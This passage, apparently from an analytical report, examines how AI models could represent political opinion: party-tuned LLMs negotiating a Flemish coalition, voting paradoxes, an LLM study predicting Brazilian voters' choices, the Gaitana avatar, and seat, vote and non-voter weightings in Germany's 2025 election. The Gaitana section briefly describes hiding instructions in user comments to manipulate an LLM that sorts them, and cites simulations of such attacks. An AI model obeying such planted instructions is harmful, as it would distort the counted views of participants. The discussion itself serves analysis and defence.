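Koniaris and colleagues specified in each prompt which party the model should speak for, so a party's share of the training text affects how well the model imitates that party rather than pushing every answer towards the Conservatives. They measured imitation by how similar a generated speech was to the average of the party's real speeches. Scores for the two major parties were stable across models, while those for minor parties varied more. The bishops scored 0.664 with one model despite having the fewest speeches, while the non-affiliated members, who have more text but no common outlook, scored only 0.436 with another. The measure captures vocabulary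 and style as much as policy, so a high score doesn't establish that a model reproduces the party's positions.

Balancing whole platforms also leaves an imbalance within each issue. If two platforms are equally long, but one devotes a tenth of its text to a basic income and the other a hundredth, the first party supplies ten times as much text on that question. A builder might welcome this if they think people who care more about an issue should count for more. But text is a crude measure of how much anyone cares, because parties also write at length about things that are complicated or that make good headlines. Builders who don't want this imbalance can sample by party and issue together.

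### Digital Pantheon: one model per party

Training a separate model for each party avoids the pooling problem. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, did this for each major party in the 2019 Flemish election. They then took the models of the three parties that went on to govern, N-VA (Flemish nationalists), CD&V (Christian democrats) and Open Vld (liberals), and had them negotiate a coalition agreement.

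The researchers cut each manifesto into passages and used the language model Gemma 3 to turn each passage into one or more training examples. Each example has a question a citizen might ask, a preferred answer that restates the party's commitment in the first person, and a rejected answer that argues from an opposing ideology or avoids taking a side. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 on the preferred answers so that it would say "we will" instead of "the party proposes".

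Next came direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer *c* and a rejected answer *r*, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_0(c)} - \log\frac{\pi(r)}{\pi_0(r)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer, $\pi_0$ is that probability before this stage, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Since many rejected answers are non-committal, the model learns to avoid neutral answers. That suits a negotiator, but it may also make the model less likely to answer that its party has no policy on an issue when that is true.

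Training a party's model changes only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the researchers can swap in when it is that party's turn. The number of training steps is the number of examples divided by the batch size (the number of examples per step), times the number of passes through the data. With five passes and two examples per step, a manifesto that yields 1,000 examples gets 2,500 steps and one that yields 400 gets 1,000. So every example is used equally often, and a long manifesto cannot crowd out a short one. Before each turn in the negotiation, a search retrieves up to five relevant passages from the party's manifesto and adds them to the prompt to limit what the model may concede.

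The parties are weighted during the negotiation. A *formateur*, in Belgium the politician who leads the forming of a government, drafts an agreement and revises it over four rounds. The researchers used N-VA's model for this role, instructed it to act as a neutral broker, and gave it each party's Banzhaf index. The index counts how often, across all possible coalitions, a party's departure would turn a majority into a minority. An untuned model given the same indices favoured moderate parties, so the choice of formateur also seems to affect how much weight each party gets.

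The simulation covered 22 policy areas and ran three times. A different language model, Qwen3.6, traced each of the 2,629 resulting clauses back through the parties' opening statements to their manifestos, and checked whether the clause appears in the agreement the three parties actually signed in 2019.

| Origin of the clause | Share of clauses | In the real agreement | Partly | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
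| One party's manifesto, intact | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| One party's manifesto, weakened | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Blend of competing passages | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| Opening statement, but no manifesto | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% |
| No source before the negotiation | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |
| All clauses | 100% | 9.9% | 35.9% | 54.2% |

A guarantee against forced school mergers, for example, appears word for word in N-VA's manifesto. A target of spending 1.15% of national product on education has no source and isn't in the real agreement. Over a quarter of the clauses came from no party's manifesto, even though the researchers had trained the models on manifestos and gave them passages at every turn. Mismatches came mainly from invented budgets, deadlines and institutions. In finance and budget, only 1.1% of the clauses matched fully, compared with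 23.2% in education.

It is hard to judge whether a full match for one clause in ten is good, because Van Mulders and colleagues did not run the negotiation with untrained models or check how many lines of N-VA's manifesto would match the real agreement with no negotiation at all. They measured the share of simulated clauses that match the real agreement, but not how much of the real agreement the simulation found. No human expert checked Qwen's labels either. The table does support the practical rule that a clause is more credible if someone can trace it to a manifesto.

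To measure influence, the researchers gave a party three points for a clause that survived intact, two for a weakened one and one for a share in a blend. N-VA got 40.0% of the points, CD&V 31.8% and Open Vld 28.2%, and the order was the same in all three runs. The parties held 50.0%, 27.1% and 22.9% of the coalition's 70 seats, so influence was spread more evenly than seats. Whether it was spread too evenly depends on the standard used. Each party could bring the government down, which would justify a third of the influence each. Even without Open Vld's 16 seats, the other two would have had only 54 of the Flemish parliament's 124, nine short of a majority. N-VA was both the largest party and the drafter in every run, so it is impossible to tell how much of its lead came from its size and how much from drafting.

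The agreement reflects only three platforms. The parties with the other 54 seats had no say in it, and even N-VA's voters may not want every clause that N-VA's model secured.

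## Asking citizens issue by issue instead of party by party

To learn whether N-VA's voters want a particular clause, a builder has to ask them. The builder then uses people's own answers on each policy instead of the bundle rule. The two methods can disagree on every question, even if everyone votes, all answers are honest and the counts are correct.

### Ostrogorski's paradox

Suppose two parties, X and Y, take opposite sides on three issues. Each voter cares equally about all three issues and votes for the party they agree with on more of them. The table shows which side each group of voters takes.

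| Share of voters | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | X | X | X | X |
| 20% | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 20% | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 20% | Y | Y | X | Y |
| Result | X, 60–40 | X, 60–40 | X, 60–40 | Y, 60–40 |

Y wins the election by 60 to 40. But on each of the three issues, a different 20% of voters joins X's loyal 40%, so X's position wins by 60 to 40. A policy model that adopts the platform with the most votes would give Y's answer to all three questions, while a model built from people's answers to the questions would give X's.

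The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt devised the example in 1976. Drutman, in *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, explains that they named it after Moise Ostrogorski, a sociologist who had studied British and American parties and disliked contests that mix several issues. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, reproduces the paradox with only five voters: two who agree with X on every issue and one from each mixed group.

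Whichever of the eight possible platforms a policy model adopts, a majority would prefer another one. Majority rule therefore gives no reason to treat the issue-by-issue result as the real majority view and Y's victory as an accident of packaging. Suppose Y's platform is switched to X's positions one issue at a time. Each switch changes nothing else, so 60% prefer the new platform to the previous one, and after three switches the platform is X's. But 60% also prefer Y's platform to X's, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

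The bundle rule can also get the majority wrong in less contrived cases. In the invented country of 100 adults, it counts 41 of the 76 voters as against a basic income (everyone who chose A or C) and 35 as in favour. But if four of A's 30 voters disagree with their party on this issue, and all the other voters agree with theirs, the true count is 39 to 37 in favour.

### Few people want a whole bundle

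Vote for Policies, a British website that campaigns for higher turnout, ran a questionnaire before the 2019 general election that hid the parties' names. Users picked from one to 15 issues. For each issue, they chose among the parties' sets of policies, and at the end they learned whose policies they had chosen. *One vote, one party* (2020), the website's analysis of 1,079,640 responses, reports that just 1.9% of users chose the same party's policies on every issue they picked.

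The 1.9% figure excludes 41,907 people who picked only one issue and 179,069 who picked all 15, which the form let them do with one click. Including both groups raises the figure to 5.4%, but more than 70% of that 5.4% are people who picked one issue and so could only choose one party. Among everyone who picked at least two issues, about 1.6% stayed with one party. Of those who picked two issues, 25.7% did so, compared with about 17% if they had chosen among six parties at random. Of those who picked six, the median number, 0.6% did.

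The users chose to take the survey, and close to 90% lived in England. The format also exaggerates how much people disagree with their party. A Labour supporter who finds Labour's and the Greens' housing policies equally good has to pick one, and picking the Greens' counts as mixing parties. So very few users liked one party's policies best on everything, but many may have found the policies they passed over from their own party acceptable.

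A two-party system gives people less opportunity to mix positions from different parties, yet most Americans do. Drutman looked at four subjects before the 2024 election: abortion, health care, immigration, and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. About 27% of the electorate agreed with the Democrats on all four and 15% with the Republicans, while the other 58% didn't fully agree with either party. Agreeing with a party on three of the four subjects went with different levels of support for its candidate. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 54% to 21% among people who sided with the Democrats on three, while Trump led by 70% to 4% among those who sided with the Republicans on three. Voters' priorities may explain the difference, but a vote alone doesn't reveal them.

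Drutman wants more parties so that voters can choose among more bundles. That would help voters, but it wouldn't fix the bundle rule. The British questionnaire offered up to six parties, and few users matched any of them. The 38 statements in Germany's Wahl-O-Mat allow about 275 billion combinations of "agree" and "disagree", and 29 parties can cover very few of those.

Party platforms can also fail to reflect the views of the public as a whole. Günther (2024), in *Political Representation Gaps and Populism*, compared the answers of 27,069 citizens from 27 European countries and 994 parliamentarians to identical policy questions from around 2009. On cultural issues such as immigration and the punishment of criminals, the average parliamentarian was about one standard deviation more liberal than the average voter in the same country. (On a bell curve, someone one standard deviation more liberal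 than average is more liberal than about 84% of people.) Economic gaps were smaller, and whether parliamentarians were to the left or right of voters varied by country and issue.

Nearly all established parties were more culturally liberal than the average voter, and their official positions were as far from voters as their parliamentarians' votes were. A model built by averaging those parties' platforms would therefore be more culturally liberal than the average citizen, though it would match that citizen better on economics than on culture. Right-wing populist parties close the cultural gap but are more market-oriented than the electorate. If someone votes for one of them because of immigration, that person also counts as supporting its economic programme under the bundle rule.

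Günther found that parliamentarians and citizens differ in Swiss referendums, where both vote on the same questions, in much the same way as they do in surveys. This suggests that survey answers are a reasonable guide to what people would actually decide. Differences in political knowledge don't fully explain the cultural gap, which remained when Günther compared parliamentarians with citizens of similar backgrounds who got full marks on a political quiz. The European data are old, but in German surveys from 2009 to 2021 neither citizens' attitudes nor parties' positions changed much. Voters did, however, come to care more about immigration.

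### The Brazilian experiment

Nobody can ask every citizen about every policy. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested whether language models could predict the answers that people had not given. Their data came from Brazucracia, a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The site showed volunteers two policy proposals at a time, such as investing in clean energy and strengthening a programme of subsidised pharmacies, and asked which they preferred. The proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right.

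There were 67 proposals, which make 2,211 possible pairs. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices, or about 33 each, so a typical person judged 1.5% of the pairs.

Gudiño and colleagues fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants. Each training example listed a person's traits, such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning, along with two proposals and the one that person had picked. The researchers added a copy of each example with the proposals in reverse order, because the order can influence a model's answer. The models then predicted the choices of the other half. LLaMA-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B were right 69–70% of the time. BERT, an older and much smaller model, scored 50.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

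The researchers mainly compared the language models with the bundle rule, which here predicts that a left-wing participant always picks the proposal from Lula's programme and a conservative the one from Bolsonaro's. They split the choices into four kinds, by the participant's leaning and the programme the proposal came from, which gave 24 comparisons across six models. The language model did better in 21 of them. The exceptions were Mistral, Falcon and Gemma 7B on left-wing participants who chose a Bolsonaro policy. For left-wing participants and Lula's proposals, the bundle rule was right 71% of the time and every language model at least 80%. The models were also right in 65–77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the bundle rule makes no prediction.

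Gudiño and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 a summary of the favourite candidate's programme instead of fine-tuning it on people's choices. This is close to building a model from platforms. It reproduced the group's preferences less well than the fine-tuned model did, especially when the researchers had many participants' choices to train on.

A builder usually needs the group's view more than any individual's. The researchers measured it with a version of the Borda score. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times people picked proposal *i* over proposal *j*, the score of *i* is

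$$W_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j (w_{ij} + w_{ji})}$$

This score is the share of its comparisons that a proposal won. The researchers calculated the scores from a random sample of participants, then from all 267, and compared the two sets using *R*², which reaches 100% when they line up perfectly. A sample of 5%, about 13 people, gave an *R*² of roughly 30%. The researchers then used a model trained on those 13 people to predict the choices of about 50 others. Adding these predictions to the sample raised *R*² to roughly 75%. With a quarter of the participants in the sample, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points, and the method was of little use once the sample included more than about 30% of participants.

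That is a large gain for a small sample, but the models may mostly have learned which proposals nearly everyone likes, rather than what particular kinds of people want. Leaving out traits such as education or location made little difference to the accuracy of the group's scores. A stricter comparison than the bundle rule would be a rule that ignores the person and always picks the proposal that did better among the participants in the training data.

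All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people more accurately than others. These gaps remained when the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group, so recruiting more conservatives might not close them. Which sex was predicted more accurately depended on the model.

Unequal accuracy can reverse a result even when everyone has the same weight. For example, if 45 liberals want a policy and 55 conservatives do not, a model that correctly predicts the views of 80% of the liberals and 65% of the conservatives will count 36 liberals and about 19 conservatives in favour. It will report 55% support when actual support is 45%.

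The findings describe these 267 volunteers, not Brazil as a whole, and they come from models of 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 and Claude 3 were already out, but the researchers could not yet fine-tune them. Some of the models they used were also unstable. When the two proposals swapped places, the least stable model kept the same prediction in less than 70% of cases. Newer models may well do better on both counts.

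Gudiño's doctoral thesis of October 2026, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, extends the approach from Brazilian citizens to Swiss parties. It uses parliamentary records to create a separate AI agent for each lawmaker, rather than taking a party's position from its official texts. Agents from the same party then deliberate and write joint statements, which the thesis compares with the party's official communications to see which cover more of its members' views. Party platforms hide disagreement among politicians as well as among voters. This method could recover some of the disagreement among politicians, but it doesn't draw on voters' views.

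### Who answers

When citizens are asked directly, the people who answer are rarely typical, a problem that party platforms don't have. Users of voting advice applications are more often male, highly educated and interested in politics than the public. *Are Single-Party Voting Advice Applications Useful?* (Thomeczek, 2026) measures how much such a group can differ from the public. Political scientists in Potsdam had built a questionnaire from the first manifesto of the BSW, a German party founded in January 2024 around the politician Sahra Wagenknecht. More than 50,000 people used it to see how well they matched the party. Thomeczek compared them with a random sample of more than 8,000 people from around the time of the 2025 federal election.

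Voters of the far-right AfD made up 5.5% of the questionnaire's users and 19.8% of the probability sample. A questionnaire about one party attracts people curious about that party, so the gap is probably wider than it would be in a general application. Most users had also answered about a year before the survey.

The usual fix is to give each AfD voter a weight of 19.8/5.5, or 3.6, and everyone else a weight of 80.2/94.5, or 0.85. This can change whether a policy has majority support. If 90% of AfD voters and 42% of everyone else favour a policy, support is 44.6% without the weights and 51.5% with them.

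Weighting works if the AfD voters who took part think like those who didn't. Thomeczek's results are fairly encouraging on this point. Even for AfD voters, the weighted data largely matched the probability sample on which traits and opinions go with support for the party, although for the BSW the weighted data tended to overstate how strong those links are. But a builder needs to know how many people want a policy, and a dataset can correctly show who tends to want it while getting the total wrong. Earlier research by Toshkov and Romeijn, cited by Thomeczek, is closer to what a builder needs. They found that the policy positions of German and Dutch parties' voters were comparable in weighted application data and representative surveys.

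Non-voters' views are harder to estimate. In a Dutch election study that Thomeczek discusses, non-voters made up only 3% of people who had used an application and 9.4% of those who had not. The few non-voters who enjoy answering policy questionnaires may have little in common with the rest, and giving them a high weight would only increase their influence. Estimating the views of people who never take part requires imputation and other information about them.

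### Gaitana: a majority of users decides each vote

The makers of Gaitana, the Zenú avatar in Colombia's 2026 election, planned to use issue-by-issue answers to control real votes in Congress. Ynetnews describes the intended procedure:

1. A bill reaches Congress, perhaps 200 pages long.
2. Gaitana turns it into five infographics with the main facts and sends them to its community of more than 10,000 users.
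3. Users give their views.
4. Gaitana sorts the responses into "yes" and "no" and counts them.
5. The side with more than 50% determines how the human stand-ins vote.

Users could also propose their own subjects, such as health care or women's rights. Natalia Aase, the co-founder, told Acosta that young people aged 14 to 25 from one Zenú community had developed the tool, and that it digitises their custom of men, women and young people gathering around tables to discuss a subject until they agree. The software's 50% threshold is much lower than that, so a vote of 51 to 49 would pass even though people at the table would presumably keep talking.

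The seats are for Indigenous people, but accounts differ on who the users are. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race* reports that the infographics go to the Zenú community, Ynetnews mentions Indigenous and Afro-Colombian members, and according to Acosta any Colombian citizen could subscribe. If most users were not Indigenous, they could commit an Indigenous seat to a vote that most Indigenous people oppose. Gaitana also campaigned as an environmentalist and defender of animal rights, but the procedure would require a vote against any environmental bill that most users opposed.

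The project received fewer than 3,000 votes in the election, while the lists that won the two Indigenous seats in the Senate received about 88,000 and 73,000. The project had more than three times as many users as voters. Some users may have been too young to vote, and others may have been interested without wanting the avatar in Congress.

Acosta reports that the candidacy raised questions about why Colombia's electoral authority had accepted it and what its makers intended. Aase replied that the media had misunderstood the project, because humans lead it and no AI was going to Congress. That answers the legal worry but creates another, because in Aase's account, once users reached a consensus, the people in the seats would "decide the direction of the proposed laws". This leaves them more freedom than a rule that fixes each vote.

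On manipulation, Aase said that every decision needs the approval of at least 100 people, that the platform records its data on a blockchain, and that nobody can manipulate a hundred people without knowing who they are. A blockchain makes it hard to change a record later, but it doesn't prove that a hundred accounts belong to a hundred people or that those people are Indigenous. Anonymity makes both harder to check. The threshold is also only 1% of 10,000 users, so if 300 people respond to a bill that attracts little interest, 151 of them can decide it.

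The makers' plan also lets the software influence the outcome when it picks the facts for the infographics and when it decides whether a hesitant comment means "yes" or "no". If a language model sorts the comments, a participant can try to hide instructions to it in one of them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* includes simulations of such attacks on AI-written consensus statements, and their success varied with the balance of opinion and the attacker's rhetoric. According to Ynetnews, Carlos Redondo, Gaitana's creator and Senate candidate, acknowledges that data security and the way the system combines diverse opinions need work. He describes the project mainly as a challenge to sitting politicians and how they make decisions.

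### The case for bundles

Voting for a party's platform saves people the effort of studying 200-page bills, even in infographic form. A party can also choose policies that fit together, while majority votes on separate issues may produce policies that don't. The example below has five citizens in a country that can't cut its other spending. It uses a pattern of answers from Miller, with policies added.

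| Citizen | Introduce a basic income | No new taxes | No new borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes, 3–2 | yes, 3–2 | yes, 3–2 |

Each citizen's plan is consistent, but the majority supports a basic income without the tax to fund it, a combination none of the five asked for. A system like Gaitana, which votes on each bill separately, could support the basic income in March and reject the tax for it in May. A policy model built from separate answers would make the same mistake, and a user who asked it only about the basic income wouldn't notice.

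Deciding each issue separately can also leave most people dissatisfied. In the table for Ostrogorski's paradox, X's position wins every issue, yet 60% of voters lose on two issues out of three. Miller calls this Anscombe's paradox, and it is a reason to think that the 60% who voted for Y voted sensibly.

Bundles also let people trade what they care about less for what they care about more. Drutman describes a harsher version of the paradox, also from Rae and Daudt. The three groups of 20% now agree with Y on only one issue each, a different one for each group, but that issue matters more to them than the other two together. X's position has 80% support on every issue, and Y still wins 60% of the vote. Those voters prefer the bargain because each gets what they want most and gives up two things they want less, though Drutman sees it as intense minorities ruling over a majority. A model built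 from yes-or-no answers would reject Y's position on all three issues, by 80 to 20 each time.

Actual platforms can still be incoherent. The Synthetic Party's basic income would cost more than Denmark produces, and established parties also promise things they can't pay for. The advantage of a platform is that a party has to offer its policies together and defend the total, and a builder can ask citizens to do the same. The Brazilian comparisons did this in part, since participants had to rank one proposal above another instead of approving both. A builder could attach a cost to each proposal and fund them from the top of the ranking until the money runs out. Somebody would have to estimate the costs and show them to participants before they choose, because a proposal's popularity may depend on its cost.

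## How weights for large parties, minor parties and non-voters change the result

Once a builder knows what each group wants, whether from platforms or from people's own answers, someone has to decide how much each group counts. One formula covers all the usual choices. If group *g* has $n_g$ members, each with weight $w_g$, and a share $p_g$ of them favours a policy, then overall support is

$$S = \frac{\sum_g w_g\, n_g\, p_g}{\sum_g w_g\, n_g}$$

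Giving everyone a weight of 1 produces the ordinary percentage. A weight of 0 leaves a group out, and a weight of $1/n_g$ per member, where $n_g$ is the number of people in the group, makes all groups count equally. When a model learns from manifestos, the length of the texts can set these weights by accident, but here the builder chooses them.

### One electorate, five results

In the invented country of 100 adults, parties A (30 voters) and C (11) oppose a basic income. Party B (26) supports it, as do parties D, E and F, which have 3 voters each and no seats. Of the 24 non-voters, 16 also support it. We assume for now that all voters agree with their party.

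| Who counts, and how much | In favour | Support | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties with seats, by size | 26 of 67 | 38.8% | no |
| All parties, by votes | 35 of 76 | 46.1% | no |
| All adults equally | 51 of 100 | 51% | yes |
| All parties equally | 4 of 6 | 66.7% | yes |
| Only parties without seats | 9 of 9 | 100% | yes |

People's opinions are the same in every row. Adding the non-voters to the voters turns a "no" into a "yes", so it matters how much each non-voter counts. If a voter weighs 1 and a non-voter weighs *w*, "yes" wins when

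$$\frac{35+16w}{76+24w} > \frac{1}{2}, \quad\text{that is, when } w > 0.75$$

If a builder reduces the weight of non-voters by 10%, perhaps because their views are less certain, the answer is still "yes", but a 30% reduction changes it to "no".

If non-voters count as much as voters, "yes" needs more than 15 of the 24 non-voters to win. With exactly 15, the country splits 50–50, so if a survey finds 16 in favour, an error of about four percentage points is enough to erase the majority. If 14 were in favour, a non-voter would have to count more than 1.5 times as much as a voter for "yes" to win. If only 12 were in favour, no weight would be high enough.

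The general rule is that a group pulls the total towards its own share. The pull depends on the group's part of the total weight, *s*, and on how far its share lies from that of everyone else:

$$S = S_{\text{others}} + s\,(p_g - S_{\text{others}})$$

At equal weight, non-voters make up 24% of the total. They are about 21 points more favourable than voters, so including them raises the result by about 5 points. Weights make little difference where groups agree.

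Voters often disagree with their party, and this usually brings the groups closer together. Suppose that 6 of A's 30 voters and 2 of C's 11 favour a basic income, while 4 of B's 26 and one voter each in D, E and F oppose it. Support is then 44.8% among voters of the parties with seats, 47.4% among all voters and 52% among all adults. It is 53.8% when every party has equal weight and 66.7% among voters of the parties without seats. The gap between the lowest and highest figures shrinks from 61 points to 22, because the bundle rule had treated every party as unanimous. None of the five answers changes, but "yes" now wins if a non-voter counts more than half as much as a voter, a lower threshold than before.

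The answers could change with the number of dissenters. In the earlier example of the bundle rule, four dissenters in A were enough to produce a majority for the policy among all voters, and eight would produce one among voters of the parties with seats. Parliament would still reject the policy as long as its members follow their platforms.

### Reasons for each weighting

A model that represents parliament should weight parties by seats, because parliament has a mandate to govern and its majority makes the law. The usual argument for an electoral threshold is that too many small parties make it hard to form a stable government. That argument doesn't apply to a policy model, so a builder who copies the threshold needs another reason to ignore the people who voted for D, E and F.

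Weighting by votes counts every voter equally, including those whose party won no seats. Weighting by adults gives citizens who did not vote the same weight as voters.

Giving each party equal weight is instead a way to represent the diversity of ideas in a country. For that purpose, D's proposal is worth hearing even if only three people voted for it. But equal weights work better for listing positions than for reaching a single verdict, because you can't infer how many people hold a view from how many parties do.

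Degressive weighting falls between weighting parties by their votes and weighting them equally. It gives a larger group more weight than a smaller one, but less than in proportion to its size, usually to protect small groups from always being outvoted. In the European Parliament, Germany has 96 seats for about 84 million inhabitants and Malta has 6 for fewer than 600,000, so an inhabitant of Malta counts roughly nine times as much as one of Germany.

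Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, gave a mathematical argument for one such weighting in 1946. Imagine that *n* people vote yes or no and that each is as likely to choose one as the other. A single person decides the outcome only when the others split evenly, which for large *n* happens with probability of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

Each person in a group four times as large has half the chance of casting the deciding vote. If many groups form a council and one delegate casts each group's whole weight as a block, people in every group have about equal influence when each delegate's voting power is proportional to the square root of the group's size.

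All three weightings are cases of one formula, in which a group of *n* people has weight $n^{\alpha}$. Weighting by votes means α = 1, weighting parties equally means α = 0, and Penrose's rule means α = ½. For the six invented parties, again assuming that each party's voters are unanimous, Penrose's rule gives 53.9% support, and "yes" wins for any α below about 0.7.

Penrose's argument fits most policy models poorly. Real voters influence one another and don't choose at random. More importantly, the argument concerns delegates who cast a block vote. A builder who knows what share of each party's voters favours a policy doesn't need block votes and can give everyone equal influence by counting each person once.

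With any α below 1, a party can also gain weight by splitting. A party that divides into *k* equal parts multiplies its total weight by $k^{1-\alpha}$. If all parties count equally, A could split into four and reduce support from four parties out of six to four out of nine, which reverses the answer. Under Penrose's rule, A only has to split in two to reverse it, because support then falls from 53.9% to 48.2%. Splitting doesn't change a party's total weight when parties are weighted by votes, and under a threshold it can leave the parts too small to count. Merging can have the opposite effect. If D, E and F merged, they would have 11.8% of the vote and enter parliament together.

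In Germany, for example, several members of Die Linke, a left-wing party, left and helped found BSW. If each party had equal weight, the split would have doubled the two parties' combined weight on every issue where they still agree. In the 2025 election, BSW instead fell just below the threshold for entering parliament.

### Germany in February 2025

In Germany's 2025 federal election, turnout was 82.5%, and 13.7% of the votes went to parties that won no seats, up from under 9% in 2021 (Federal Returning Officer, *2025 Bundestag election*, 2025). These parties received 6,816,156 votes (Federal Returning Officer, *Bundestagswahl 2025, Arbeitstabellen*, 2025). A model of parliament would leave out these voters and the roughly 10.6 million non-voters, about 17.4 million people in total, compared with about 14.2 million who voted for the winning conservative alliance, CDU/CSU.

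More than a third of the lost votes were for BSW. It won 4.981%, which was 9,529 votes short of the 5% threshold, according to a draft decision by the election review committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. With those extra votes, BSW would have received about 34 of the 630 seats. CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD), who formed the government with 328 seats, would have had about 310, too few for a majority. The SSW, which represents the Danish and Frisian minorities, won a seat with 0.15% of the vote because the threshold does not apply to it. In *No More "Overhang Seats" in the Bundestag*, Lyubarev considers the threshold excessively high.

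How these weights affect particular policies depends on the parties' positions. All the parties received the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, and all but one answered. *Analysis of the 2025 Bundestag elections. Part 2 of 4* (Tangian, 2025) compares their answers with opinion polls on the same subjects. The table below combines the answers with the official votes and seats for three of the statements: that the federal government should have more power over schools, that all motorways should have a speed limit, and that Germany should allow national referendums. It treats CDU/CSU as one party, ignores neutral answers and gives the share in favour among the rest.

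| Weighting | Power over schools | Speed limit | Referendums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 42.7% | 42.9% | 42.4% |
| Votes | 50.01% | 39.4% | 45.7% |
| Square root of votes | 62.1% | 46.6% | 54.9% |
| All parties equally | 60.0% | 56.5% | 72.0% |
| Only parties without seats, by votes | 96.4% | 17.6% | 62.9% |
| Opinion polls | 75.3% | 57.9% | 62.4% |

On schools, adding the lost votes reverses the answer, but the margin is only about 12,000 votes out of 49.6 million. CDU/CSU and the far-right AfD oppose the change and together hold 57% of the seats, but nearly every sizeable party below the threshold supports it. On the speed limit, adding the lost votes strengthens the opposition, because BSW and the liberal FDP are against a limit. So a builder can't assume that counting minor parties moves a model in any particular political direction.

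The schools statement is also the only one of the 38 on which the majority by votes differs from the majority by seats. Ignoring 6.8 million people is hard to defend in principle, but in this election it would rarely have changed a yes-or-no answer.

Giving every party equal weight would have changed far more, reversing parliament's position on more than a dozen of the 38 statements. Counting the CDU and CSU as separate parties lowers support for federal power over schools from 60% to 57.7%. Neutral answers also affect the result. The SPD took no side on referendums, so its 120 seats are left out of that calculation.

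With party positions fixed, non-voters can decide some of these questions but not others. At equal weight, federal power over schools would win if about half of them favoured it, and referendums would win if about 70% did. The speed limit would need practically all of them. Yet in the poll Tangian uses, 55% of people favour a speed limit and 40% oppose one. Weights can't explain this gap, because even if every non-voter and everyone who voted for a party that supports the limit were in favour, at least a tenth of the people who voted for parties against it would have to disagree with their party.

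By the same calculation, more than a third of the opposing parties' voters must disagree with their parties on schools, where 73% were in favour and 24% against. That poll dates from 2023, and some people will have changed their minds since. Still, the bundle rule would very probably make a model misrepresent what these voters want, whatever weights the builder chose.

### How well a parliament matches public opinion

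Tangian summarises such comparisons with two measures. For each statement *q*, let $r_q$ be the share of people on the party's side, leaving out those without an opinion. On military support for Ukraine, 68% were in favour and 27% against, so a party in favour scores 68/95, or 0.72. Over *m* statements, a party's popularity is its average score, and its universality is the share of statements on which it sides with at least half of the public:

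$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{q=1}^{m} r_q, \qquad U = \frac{\text{number of statements with } r_q \geq 0.5}{m}$$

The measures can also be applied to a whole parliament, using the position held by most of its seats on each statement. The 2025 Bundestag has a popularity of 47% and a universality of 49%. Tossing a coin on every statement would give about 50% on both. Popularity could not have exceeded 71% even if parliament had sided with most of the public on every statement, because the public is divided.

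The Bundestag averages 48.5% across both measures, down from 61.1% in 2021. *Improving policy representation of the German Bundestag by an alternative election method* (Tangian, 2016) found about 50% for the parliament elected in 2013. These changes are hard to interpret because each election has its own statements and polls.

At least seven of the 37 polls are a bad match for their statements. For example, Tangian uses a survey of economists to estimate public opinion on a higher top rate of income tax. The figure for the duty to monitor suppliers is the share of food companies that had prepared for the law, and the figure for compulsory counselling before an abortion comes from a question about fining people who harass women outside counselling centres. Removing those seven polls leaves the Bundestag at 48% and 50%, so they don't explain its low score.

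The parties that fit the polls best are mostly tiny. The ecological party ÖDP, which won 0.1% of the vote, has the highest average fit at 72.5%, while the AfD, which won 20.8%, has the lowest at 39%. No party with seats is among the top ten, and vote share and fit are practically uncorrelated across the parties. This is why, when giving every party equal weight reverses parliament's position, the change is more often towards the polls than away from them. Another election could have a different set of minor parties, so this result is not a general argument for equal weights.

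Tangian considers voters' indifference to policy irrational. That is too quick, because the basic measures treat every statement as equally important, and voters don't.

Tangian also offers a version that weights each statement by the logarithm of the number of Google results for its keywords. This gives a 35-hour working week seven times the weight of cutting benefits for people who refuse jobs. The Greens' universality rises from 47% to 55%, so they go from usually siding with a minority to usually siding with a majority. Weights for issues can therefore reverse a conclusion, just as weights for people can, and these weights depend heavily on the search phrases used.

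### Weighting parties by their fit with opinion

A builder could also use these measures as weights. *Analysis of the 2025 Bundestag elections. Part 3 of 4* (Tangian, 2025) proposes a "Third Vote", in which citizens answer policy questions on the ballot. Parties that qualify for parliament then receive seats in proportion to their popularity and universality. The paper recalculates the 2025 result using polls in place of these ballots.

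| Party | Actual share of seats | Third Vote | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 33% | 16% | 25% |
| AfD | 24% | 12% | 18% |
| SPD | 19% | 18% | 18% |
| Greens | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| Die Linke | 10% | 18% | 14% |
| SSW | under 1% | 18% | 9% |

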